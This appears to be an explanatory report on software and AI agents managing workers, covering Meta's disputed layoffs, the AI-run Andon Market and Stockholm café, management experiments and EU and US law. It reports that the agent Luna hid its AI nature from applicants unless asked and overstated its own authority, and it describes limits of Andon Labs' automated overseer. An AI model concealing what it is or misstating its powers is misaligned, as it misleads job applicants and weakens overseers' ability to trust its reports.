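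All 26 plaintiffs had taken protected leave, such as parental or medical leave. According to ABC News' *26 Meta employees sue* (2026), they argue that nobody can accumulate such scores while on leave, and that Meta made no allowance for this. If an employee scores 100 a month but takes three months of parental leave that count as zero, her average for the year is 75. A colleague who worked all year at three-quarters of her pace would get the same score.

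Meta denies this. One of its personnel directors said in a sworn declaration that business leaders had made the selections using documented criteria, including job level, tenure, skills and past performance ratings, and that AI had made none of the decisions. Both sides could be partly right. If AI-assisted reviews influenced the ratings, leaders who relied on them would have acted on the software's output without using any AI to choose whom to lay off. The plaintiffs have not seen the records that would show whether this happened at Meta.

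The judge, William Orrick, refused to halt the layoffs and scheduled a further hearing for 24 August. He found that the case raised "serious questions", but not that the plaintiffs were likely to win. He said they "were not in the rooms where it happened" (The News International, *Can you prove AI fired you?*, 2026). The plaintiffs cannot sue as a group because they had signed agreements to settle disputes by private arbitration. Christine Webber, a lawyer who represents employees, pointed out that a worker who proved in arbitration that a system discriminates could not share the finding with colleagues. The small number of proven cases is therefore weak evidence that software rarely selects people for dismissal.

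In a smaller but better-documented case that summer, an AI shop manager in San Francisco recommended dismissing a worker, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to the company behind the AI (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*).

### Why hiring came first

Employers handed the screening of job applicants to software much sooner. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026), more than 90% of employers use automation to filter applicants. That figure probably includes simple filters, such as rejecting anyone without a work permit, so comparing it with the OECD's 14% for sanctions exaggerates the difference. Amazon's own practice is a better comparison. It hired 350,000 people between July and October 2020, many after a quick online screening with no interview. Some insiders called this "lights-out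 hiring" because algorithms made the decisions. Yet the company insists that no automatic system dismisses anyone.

Firms automated hiring before dismissal, even though predicting from an online form who will be a good worker is much harder than checking whether a worker has six warnings. One difference is that hiring produces far more decisions, most of them rejections. In early 2020, 382 people applied for one promotion at the Staten Island warehouse. Rejected applicants also have less power than employees, because they have no contract with the firm, have no colleagues there to support them, and seldom learn why they failed. The firm rarely finds out that it has turned away good people.

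Serious mistakes in automated hiring can go unnoticed for a long time. Shaping Tomorrow describes a Stanford study of 4 million applications that one supplier's algorithm had screened for 156 employers. The study found clear racial disparities, although the supplier's own audits had shown no bias because they lumped the results together. An employee who loses her job has much more reason to investigate than someone who never got an interview.

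How fast software takes over a decision thus seems to depend heavily on whether the people affected can see mistakes and hold the firm accountable for them. If so, automated dismissal should spread first among the workers most like applicants, such as temporary staff, recruits on probation and contractors, and long-serving employees with a union should be among the last affected. The cases above fit this pattern fairly well. Platform drivers are mostly contractors, and Amazon's ranking applies only to entry-level warehouse workers who have worked at least 160 hours.

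### Fewer shifts, worse tasks, lower pay

A firm can also punish people without sending them a warning. Suppose a shop's rota program gives preference to assistants with high sales scores. One assistant's score drops, and the next rota gives her four six-hour shifts a week instead of five. At £12 an hour, she loses £72 a week, or about £3,700 a year. A written warning would have cost her nothing straight away, and it would have told her what she had done wrong and given her something to appeal against. When her shifts are cut instead, she may think the shop is quiet and not realise that her score is the reason.

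Whether this counts as automated discipline depends on why she lost the shift and whether anybody approved it. If the program cut everyone's hours because sales had fallen, she is worse off, but nobody has disciplined her. The bad pick paths in Amazon's warehouses are similar, since somebody has to take them and there is no evidence that the software gives them to slow workers. If the program cut her hours because of her score, she has lost pay over a judgement of her work, which is discipline even if the shop never intended to punish her. And if the manager published the rota without knowing that the score affected it, the software has in effect disciplined her on its own.

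The call centres whose sentiment scores changed agents' variable pay also meet this test, at least where agents could not easily get a manager to review a call. Platforms that offer less work to people who decline too many jobs meet it too. In each case the firm can truthfully say that only people issue warnings and dismissals.

The OECD's figure of 14% may leave out many such arrangements, because the OECD classes scheduling and the assignment of clients as instruction. A manager whose rota program favours high scorers could therefore report a scheduling tool and no tool for sanctions. The OECD does find that tools likely to affect access to work or pay are less common than others, which suggests that many firms are cautious about these effects when they notice them. A firm could test whether its rota program works as a sanction by comparing employees with the same contract and availability,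 and checking whether those whose scores fell one month got fewer hours the next.

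## AI agents that manage people

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, calendars and payment cards. A rota program makes one kind of decision, and a person has to set it up for each shop. An agent can start from an instruction as broad as "run a profitable shop" and work out that the shop will need staff. It may then write the job advertisement, interview applicants, tell the people it hires when to come in, and write to them if they are late. Because the agent uses ordinary language, it can take into account a worker's reply that her train has broken down.

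One agent can instruct, monitor, evaluate and discipline the same worker, while most employers divide these functions among several programs and a human manager. An agent with all these functions may still not make every decision alone. For example, a firm can let it order stock without approval but require a person to approve every dismissal.

Most of these agents consist of a language model running in a loop. The model reads its instructions and recent messages and chooses an action, such as sending an email. Other software sends the email and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so an agent that runs for months has to save older material as notes and look them up later. If it doesn't check its notes on an employee's attendance, it may treat a tenth late arrival as the first.

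### A shop with a budget and a goal

The best-documented agent with human staff is Luna, which runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, signed a three-year lease on the shop. It also gave Luna a company payment card, an internet connection and a budget of $100,000, and told it to open a profitable shop, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). Luna designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, and chose the stock, which includes books, candles and board games. It monitors the shop through security cameras and communicates by email and telephone.

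The shop opened in April 2026. Andon Labs had left the plan to Luna, and wrote in its launch post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, that Luna hired people "because Luna knew that she needed them". Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who were curious about the project because they had no retail experience. It sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked, on the grounds that telling them would "confuse candidates" and put off good ones.

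Luna hired two full-time workers (Fortune, 2026) but soon failed at scheduling, one of a manager's simplest tasks. According to The Next Web, Luna lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. SFist (2026) reports that this happened on opening day. An ordinary scheduling program would have shown the empty shift in advance. Luna also made mistakes in purchasing and hiring, which scheduling programs don't do. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 it didn't need up for sale, and it tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront.

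Luna has probably run on at least three AI models. SFist's April report names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In August, The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) named Claude Opus 4.8, although The Next Web still named Sonnet 4.6 that month. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that by December, a screen on the shop's counter listed Claude Fable 5.2. An employee who worked there throughout would have had a manager with the same name but a different underlying model. These changes make it hard to judge how well Luna manages people, because most of the published incidents involve the older models.

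### Seventeen late arrivals

Luna recommended dismissing a worker that summer. It had written an employee handbook six days before it hired the worker, according to TechFeed's Japanese summary of a report in The Decoder. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. The worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, including one when the worker was alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late.

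The worker was on time for only six shifts, so the third late arrival came by the ninth shift. If the lateness was unexcused and those shifts fell within 30 days, a simple program that counted late arrivals would have issued a written warning at that point. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals because it had lost track of its own handbook. It gave the worker informal warnings and arranged extra training, but for months it took no action under the contract.

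Staff at Andon Labs then stepped in and asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna first recommended a formal warning. A staff member told it that the worker had already received warnings, and after further prompting Luna agreed to a dismissal. Lab staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

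In terms of the four degrees of delegation, Luna recommended the dismissal but did not decide it. The people who asked for the recommendation also did much to shape it. Asking whether somebody is "really the right fit" usually signals doubt, and language models respond readily to such hints. The reminder about past warnings was fair, since a manager should know about them, but it also removed the main reason for a milder penalty. Andon Labs acknowledged that it "had to remind her to act", and its co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human manager would have dismissed the worker much sooner.

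Andon Labs also replayed the scenario with other models. The most advanced ones reached the same verdict as Luna, while weaker ones were more hesitant. This is some evidence that better models are more willing to dismiss people. But answering a question about one worker, with the relevant history provided, is much easier than noticing the problem among everything else that happens in a shop. To test that ability, the lab could give each model several months of messages and camera records without asking about lateness, and see whether it raised the subject.

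The case also needed little judgement. Few managers would have hesitated over a worker who had reportedly charged snacks to the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission. Luna's handling of the case doesn't show how an agent would treat someone who was late five times because their child was ill.

Andon Labs called this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human. The claim is plausible if it covers only agents built on language models, because simpler software had already removed people from their work. In 2020, for example, Amazon's attendance system dismissed an employee who was trying to return from leave.

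### What Luna could and could not decide

Andon Labs is the legal employer of the shop's workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so a worker with a complaint about pay or dismissal can hold a company responsible. In its launch post, the company promised that no one's livelihood depended "on an AI's judgment alone", and added "For now." Petersson said the lab would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, but did not regard this dismissal as one.

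*On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name for the shop's website, describes Luna as having more authority. It answers "technically yes" to whether Luna could fire employees, and denies that engineers were "pulling levers behind a curtain". The later dismissal shows why an agent's description of its own authority is poor evidence. Luna could write to a worker that the job was over, but only Andon Labs could end the contract.

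The lab's methods for monitoring its agents also had limits. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an earlier arrangement in which an automated overseer read an agent's messages in overlapping batches. The overseer lacked context and often could not verify whether the agent was truthful, so the lab periodically gave a reasoning model the agent's full history to search for misbehaviour. A false claim about an employee would be especially hard to catch from messages alone, because an overseer that reads "she arrived 20 minutes late" can't check it without the door records.

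Workers in the shop had some power over Luna, mainly because they could see and touch things that it couldn't. One of them, Felix, told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reprints parts of the interview. Felix sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back, to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when staff needed time off.

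He had much less power over sales. Customers had to order from Luna by telephone, and staff could not take payment themselves. When two members of a digital psychiatry team from a Boston hospital visited in June, Luna was offline and the employee on duty had no authority to accept payment. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna to buy two mugs, which arrived broken. A shop assistant can normally sell a mug without asking a manager, so in this respect Luna's staff had less discretion than workers in an ordinary shop.

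Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for the start-up behind it. A reporter for the news site SFGate complained that Luna still needed people to "rubber stamp" its decisions. If Andon Labs approves whatever Luna proposes, then Luna has real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, even if it has little formal authority. In the case of the late worker, however, staff raised the matter and kept asking after Luna had suggested something milder, so they held most of the real authority over that decision.

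### The shop since the summer, and a café in Stockholm

Andon Market was still losing money in September, when SFGate reported that Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. Revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model alone. In early December, KQED photographed a screen showing $26,247.21, which may be the remaining money or the sales to date. Andon Labs had said from the beginning that it didn't expect the shop to be lucrative.

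The lab's café in Stockholm has done no better. An agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, began running it in mid-April with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged the electricity, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, advertised for staff on LinkedIn and sent the baristas instructions on Slack. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and several first-aid kits for a handful of employees. By May it had spent more than $16,000 and made $5,700 in sales.

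Mona's mistakes created work and trouble for its staff. On some days it ordered the bread too late, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the repeated purchases on Mona's context window, because Mona could no longer use the record of an old order once it had dropped out of the window. The same weakness caused Luna to lose its handbook. A human manager who forgot an order might still notice the gloves piled up in the storeroom.

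*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. An agent that answers messages and checks stock costs money even when no customers come in, which makes it unusually expensive for a tiny café. A chain could spread some of these costs over many customers. Many new cafés run by people also fail, and neither business has a comparison shop with the same rent, the same budget and a human manager, so it is impossible to tell how much of the loss is due to the AI.

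In September, Andon Labs began offering others Pion, the system it uses for its own businesses. Pion gives agents email, telephone, banking and a web browser, and is still available only as a research preview with a waiting list. Its customers might not copy the protections at Andon Market. A small employer that buys an agent to save on a manager's salary has less reason than a research lab to read the agent's logs before approving a dismissal.

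### Experiments with larger groups

Controlled experiments can measure the effect of an AI manager, although most have tested one function at a time. The largest concerns hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice agent based on a language model, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire.

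Applicants whom the AI interviewed received 12% more job offers, were 18% more likely to start work, and were 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. When applicants had the choice, 78% picked the AI. These results make Luna's short telephone interviews look less reckless, but in the experiment a person judged the interviews, a step that Luna skipped. The experiment supports using AI to collect information about applicants, but does not show whether AI should choose among them.

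*The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback* (2021), by Siliang Tong, Nan Jia and colleagues, describes a field experiment on another management function, performance feedback. It took place at a financial technology company before language models were in common use. Employees did roughly 13% better with feedback from an AI system than with feedback from human managers. However, employees who learned that their feedback came from AI did about 5% worse than those who believed it came from a person. An employer could keep the whole gain only by misleading its staff, which would be wrong and would probably stop working once they found out.

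Openly automated management fared better in an experiment on task allocation. Matthew Gombolay and colleagues (2015) had people and robots assemble kits together and varied who divided up the work. The robot's scheduling program allocated tasks more efficiently than people did, and participants preferred to leave the allocation to it. Better allocation let the team finish sooner, and nobody's pay or job was at stake. The program was also a scheduler of the kind that warehouses use, and its role did not involve persuading anyone.

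People seem less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. Lukas Lanz, Roman Briker and Fabiola Gerpott (2024) found this in four experiments with 1,701 participants in total. Participants attributed less of a mind to the AI, which partly explained the difference. In Simon's terms, workers may have a narrower area of acceptance for an AI supervisor, at least for orders they find objectionable. That would be a useful safeguard if it persists in real jobs, where refusing an order can cost a worker money. The experiments do not show whether people also follow an AI's ordinary instructions less often.

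Between them, these studies cover interviewing, feedback, allocation and obedience. None tested one agent on all of these for months and compared it with a human manager. Andon Market comes closest in the range and length of the agent's work, but it has too few employees to support any general claim. A retail chain could run the missing experiment by putting agents in charge of 50 randomly chosen shops out of 100, keeping the same dismissal rules in all of them, and comparing sales, staff turnover and complaints after a year.

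### Block and the work of middle managers

Large companies are more likely to start by using AI for the coordinating work of middle managers. Block, the American company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, has set out the most ambitious version of this idea. In a March 2026 essay, *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, and board member Roelof Botha argued that companies have layers of managers mainly to relay information. One person can keep track of only a few others, so each manager gathers news from a small team, passes a summary up and brings decisions back down.

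Dorsey and Botha propose that AI do this instead. Block's staff mostly work remotely and leave records of what they do, such as messages, code, plans and decisions. An AI system could combine these into a constantly updated picture of the company, which anyone could consult without going through a manager. The essay leaves three kinds of role for people:

- Individual contributors build and run the company's products.
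- Directly responsible individuals own a particular problem for a limited time and can draw on other teams to solve it.
- Player-coaches do such work themselves while they also train and support others.

Much of a middle manager's work fits the first half of this argument. An engineer who needs to know whether another team has finished its part of a payment system may now ask her manager, who asks the other team's manager, who asks the engineer concerned. A system that reads both teams' records could answer her in seconds. It would help less if the two teams disagreed about whose project should wait, because somebody has to choose and the losing team has to accept the choice.

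Block's most visible change came before the essay, in February 2026, when the company announced that it would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. Dorsey credited AI tools and smaller, flatter teams. Sceptics pointed out that Block's staff had more than tripled between 2019 and 2022, so part of the cut may have reversed earlier overhiring, and Dorsey acknowledged that the company had hired too many people during the pandemic. A cut of this size would have removed many managers even if Block had used no AI, so it is not evidence that software has taken over their work.

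Critics of such plans also object that managers do much more than pass on information. Managers notice when someone is struggling, settle quarrels, argue for a colleague's promotion and take the blame when a project fails. Dorsey and Botha partly answer this with the player-coach, who looks after people's development. But a player-coach with 15 people to support and a full programming job will have little time for any of them.

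### Where a manager's authority goes

Removing managers does not by itself give authority to AI. A company of 6,000 people has about 750 managers if each has eight direct reports, but needs only 300 if each has 20. It could cut 450 managers by making that change, without giving software any power. The consultancy Gartner predicted that a fifth of organisations would use AI to flatten their structures by the end of 2026. That prediction is also about managers' jobs, and could come true without an AI deciding anything about a worker.

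Someone or something else has to take over the authority those managers held. Suppose one of them used to decide which of two faults in an app his team fixed first. After he leaves, his engineers might decide between themselves, which would give workers more authority. The chief executive might read an AI-written summary and send the team an order, which would move the decision up the hierarchy. Or a program might rank the faults and assign the top one to an engineer without anyone's approval. Only in this last case would software hold the manager's authority. Block's design is meant to give much of the authority to the people responsible for a particular problem, though executives with a live picture of the whole company would also find it much easier to intervene.

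Flattening can still shift real authority to software later. A manager who spends 16 hours a week on his direct reports can give eight people two hours each, but 20 people only 48 minutes each. With less time for each person, he will rely more on the system's summaries or scores, much as the overloaded boss in Aghion and Tirole's model approves proposals she hasn't studied. A company could check for this by recording how often its remaining managers depart from the system's suggestions as their teams grow.

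### When AI takes the place of a worker or a manager

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) presents a simple economic model of why firms have managers. The model also suggests which jobs AI will take over as it improves. In the model, workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest to someone who knows more. The firm therefore doesn't have to teach everyone everything, and its experts have time for the problems that need them.

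Take a help desk where each adviser receives one case an hour and can solve 80% of them. A specialist can solve all of them and needs 15 minutes to help an adviser with a hard one. If *z* is the share of cases that advisers solve alone and *h* is the specialist's time per question as a fraction of an hour, one specialist can support

*n* = 1 / (*h* × (1 − *z*)) = 1 / (0.25 × 0.2) = 20 advisers.

Together these 21 people solve 20 cases an hour. If they all worked separately, the advisers would solve 16 and the specialist one, for a total of 17. The specialist contributes more by answering questions than by taking cases.

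Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs add AI to this kind of model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025). The AI's role depends on how its knowledge compares with the people's. Suppose first that it can solve the easiest 60% of cases. It can then take every incoming case and pass on the remaining 40%. Advisers can solve half of those, and the specialist can solve the rest. The AI now does the routine work, and the advisers have moved up to handling exceptions.

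Now suppose a better AI can solve 95% of cases. The advisers can't help it with the other 5%, which are too hard for them as well, but they can still use its help. If advisers take the cases and ask the AI whenever they are stuck, only 5% of cases reach a specialist. One specialist can then support 1 / (0.25 × 0.05) = 80 advisers instead of 20, so a help desk of 80 advisers would need one specialist instead of four. The AI has taken over most of the specialists' work, and people who know less than the AI do the routine work with its support.

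Ide and Talamàs find this reversal for AI that can work autonomously. Basic AI pushes people towards solving exceptional problems, while advanced AI pushes them towards routine work. They also find that autonomous AI mainly benefits the people who know the most, while AI that can only advise mainly benefits those who know the least. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, so a rule that confined AI to advice would help the least knowledgeable but shrink the economy as a whole.

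The model is heavily simplified. It assumes that there are always more problems to work on, so nobody becomes unemployed. It also ranks all knowledge on a single scale, so anyone who can solve a hard problem can solve every easier one. Luna doesn't fit on this scale, because it can negotiate with suppliers and write a handbook but can't tell an electrical cover from a coaster. Felix knows more than Luna about the shop floor and less about the deliveries, so it would be efficient for each to ask the other for help.

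In Garicano's arrangement, workers handle common cases themselves and send only unusual ones to their manager. Andon Market did nearly the opposite. Felix had to send Luna every sale, although he could have sold a can of root beer without help. Luna dealt with the worker's repeated lateness on its own for months, and the people at Andon Labs learned of this unusual problem only because they went looking for it.

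A manager in Garicano's model also does less than a manager in a real firm. He answers workers' questions but doesn't give them orders, score them or dismiss them. The model can explain why a firm with good AI needs fewer specialists and supervisors, but not whether the firm will also let the AI set an adviser's hours or end her contract. That depends on things such as who is liable for a mistake and whether she would accept the decision.

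## What slows the spread: law, bargaining, cost and distrust

A firm that could let software dismiss workers may still leave the decision to a manager, because the law or a union requires it, or because the firm doesn't trust the software enough to pay for it. Most of the relevant laws require only that a person approve the dismissal, so software can still gather the evidence, score the worker and recommend dismissing her.

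### What the Platform Work Directive reserves for people

The strictest EU rules apply only to platform work. The *Platform Work Directive* (Directive (EU) 2024/2831) requires a human to make every decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that does equal harm. Software may record and recommend, but it may not suspend a driver and leave a manager to reverse the suspension later.

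Software may still allocate jobs and set prices without anyone's approval, as long as the platform tells workers which main parameters its systems use and how much each one counts. The platform must give written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect and answer a request for a review within two weeks. The staff who oversee the systems must have the authority to override them, and the platform may not punish staff for using it.

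This division makes economic sense. A manager's review of a dismissal can pay for itself. But requiring a person to approve each instruction to a warehouse picker would add £500 an hour to wages of £600 for the team of 50 in the earlier example, and the warehouse would probably give up the software.

The directive bans some kinds of monitoring even when a person is in charge. Platforms may not process data on workers' private conversations or emotional state, so they could not score couriers' calls for mood. They also may not collect data about workers when they are neither working nor offering to work, or try to predict whether workers will exercise rights such as joining a union.

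The rule on suspensions could affect many people. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared. Among 1,000 similar workers, roughly 150 would have lost access to their work for no good reason. These figures don't measure how many of the mistakes a human decision-maker would catch.

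### Four countries out of 27

Governments have to write a directive into national law before workers can rely on most of it against a company. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten other states had finished consultations or published work plans, and a few, such as Sweden and Bulgaria, already complied with parts of the directive.

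The rest may take a long time. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries without a published draft just before the deadline, including Germany and Denmark. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, had urged the government to produce one. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that miss a deadline, but it works slowly. In March 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a whistle-blower directive that Germany should have implemented by the end of 2021.

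Unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The directive bars governments from using it as a reason to lower protection, but that rule would also have to be enforced.

The directive could also change how tightly platforms manage people. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes that she is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Those facts include the platform's use of automated monitoring and decision-making. A platform that wants to avoid paying for sick leave and holidays has reason to loosen its software's control or find an intermediary to act as the employer, though the directive requires equal protection for people who work through intermediaries. The Bundesrat has suggested going further in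 food delivery by requiring platforms to employ couriers directly.

### Rules for every employer in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to employers of all kinds since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. A dismissal clearly meets this test, and a rota that cuts someone's weekly pay by a fifth probably does, but an instruction to fetch the next item doesn't.

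Article 22 of the GDPR makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must let the worker put her case and have a person intervene. Of the four degrees, the GDPR then permits the one in which software decides unless a person objects. The Platform Work Directive has no such exception for suspensions and dismissals.

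A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a manager signs it off. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score from SCHUFA, a German agency, is itself an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it when refusing a loan. By the same reasoning, a firm could be breaking the law if its managers approve every dismissal its software recommends, though courts may treat employment differently from lending.

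The Dutch data protection authority's fine against Uber shows that automated suspension was risky for companies even before the new directive. But data protection law barely addresses how hard people must work. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with it and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules.

The AI Act comes closer to regulating management. It treats AI as high-risk if employers use it to hire, promote or dismiss people, to monitor and evaluate them, or to allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. Suppliers must test and document these systems. Employers must tell workers before using them, keep logs and assign competent people to oversee them. The act doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so AI decisions could still stand unless the overseer steps in.

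These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, the EU has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. If the ban applied in Britain, it would rule out some of the sentiment analysis that call-centre staff there complain about. It doesn't cover software that looks for an angry tone in a written transcript.

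The act does not cover software that only follows simple rules, so a firm that dismisses workers after six warnings for lateness can avoid the high-risk duties by counting the warnings with an ordinary program. If the firm used a more sophisticated system that also considered why a worker was late, it would have to document and oversee that system, even if the system treated workers more fairly.

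### The Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission plans to close some of these gaps with a Quality Jobs Act. One of its main chapters would cover the use of AI and algorithms in personnel management, according to money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii* (2026). Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to apply to all sectors and to cover simple software as well as AI. They also want it to include a right to independent human review and to require employers to suspend harmful systems.

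At the start of December 2026 the act was still unpublished, though Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner in charge, hoped the Commission would adopt it early that month. On 1 December, 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters to influence the act. But EFBWW, the European federation of building workers' unions, and its two partner federations said they would judge it on how it handles subcontracting and labour agencies, not algorithms. Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) reports that Susanna Salovaara, who represents Finnish unions in Brussels, fears the political climate will weaken the new rules.

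Even a strong proposal wouldn't affect employers soon. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for national laws came five years later. At the same pace, a proposal made this month would take effect around the end of 2031, or later in countries that miss the deadline again.

### The United States and South Korea

In 2025, California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses Act" (SB 7), which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers and required them to notify workers about a wide range of automated systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that the notices would burden businesses that used even the most innocuous tools. In early 2026, the bill's sponsor, State Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed a successor, SB 947, which again focused on discipline and dismissal.

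Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have made clear that the ban on discrimination at work covers automated decisions, and have required employers to keep the relevant data for four years. From January 2027, the state's privacy rules will also cover larger businesses' use of software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about matters such as pay, work assignments and dismissal. These businesses will have to notify workers in advance and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The privacy duties don't apply if someone who understands the software's output reviews it and has the power to change the result, so the rules encourage firms to use software to recommend decisions rather than make them.

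An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate in decisions from hiring to discharge. It requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in these decisions, but it doesn't require a person to approve the decisions. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

Several states regulate work quotas. Under a California law that took effect in 2022, warehouse employers must disclose their quotas in writing and may not punish workers for missing a quota that was undisclosed or that left no time for breaks or using the toilet. In 2024 the state's labour commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million for failing to disclose quotas at two warehouses. Amazon said it had no fixed quotas because it compared workers with their peers, but the commissioner considered this exactly the kind of system the law was meant to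 prevent. Such a law can protect workers from an unreasonable quota whether a manager or a program enforces the quota.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws, but in December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so employers have to comply unless a court or Congress overrides the law. Quota laws may be safer from federal challenge than AI laws because they apply to any quota, however the employer calculates it.

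South Korea's law is similar to the GDPR. Since March 2024, people there have been able to refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or demand an explanation of it. The right to refuse does not apply if the decision rests on consent or is needed to carry out a contract. An employer could often argue that a decision is needed to carry out the employment contract, and its workers would then have only the right to an explanation.

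| Rule | Functions it mainly affects | Highest degree it leaves to software | Uses it stops outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Discipline, monitoring | Recommends suspension or dismissal | Monitoring of emotions and private conversations |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Any decision with serious effects | Recommends, or under some exceptions decides unless a person objects | None |
| AI Act | All four, if the software counts as AI | Decides unless a person objects | Inferring emotions from biometric data |
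| Illinois AI law | Mainly discipline, also hiring and promotion | Decides alone | Discriminatory uses |
| California quota law | Instruction, discipline | Decides alone | Punishment for secret quotas or quotas that prevent breaks |
| South Korean data law | Any decision with serious effects | Decides unless the worker can and does refuse | None |

### Works councils and unions

Since 1972, German employees have had a stronger power than any in this table. If a workplace has an elected works council, the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. The requirement covers most management software, including a rota program that logs who worked when, and it can delay a system or change its design before anyone uses it.

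Works councils' power hasn't kept management software out of German firms, which adopt it at close to the European average rate in the OECD's survey. Many smaller German firms have no works council, which weakens the comparison, but they adopt the software about as often as large ones. Works councils probably have more influence on what a system records and who sees the results than on whether the firm buys it.

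Elsewhere, employers often only have to consult. Under the Platform Work Directive, platforms must inform and consult platform workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing an automated system. The representatives may also bring in an expert, and the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before installation, and want collective bargaining to cover its design too.

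Consulting workers early need not make the software less useful. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved the quality of their jobs. This suggests that firms can adopt technology quickly and still give staff a say. But three firms are too few to settle the matter, and the result may not hold in countries where managers are less used to negotiating with works councils.

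The 2023 contract between the delivery company UPS and the Teamsters union shows how bargaining can limit the use of monitoring to manage workers. It bars UPS from recording drivers with cameras that face into the cab, so the company can't use such recordings to evaluate them. UPS can still track its vans, but a clause carried over from earlier contracts prevents it from dismissing a driver solely on the basis of location data, unless the driver has been dishonest.

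This clause is stricter than the usual requirement for human approval because UPS has to find a second source, while a supervisor who approves a dismissal may have looked only at the software's output. But the protection depends on a strong union, which most American workers don't have.

### Why firms hold back

When the OECD asked managers why they had not adopted algorithmic management, 79% cited cost. Outside the United States, 56% to 67% cited resistance from staff, depending on the country. Managers could give more than one reason, and some may have found it easier to say that a system was too expensive than that they didn't trust it.

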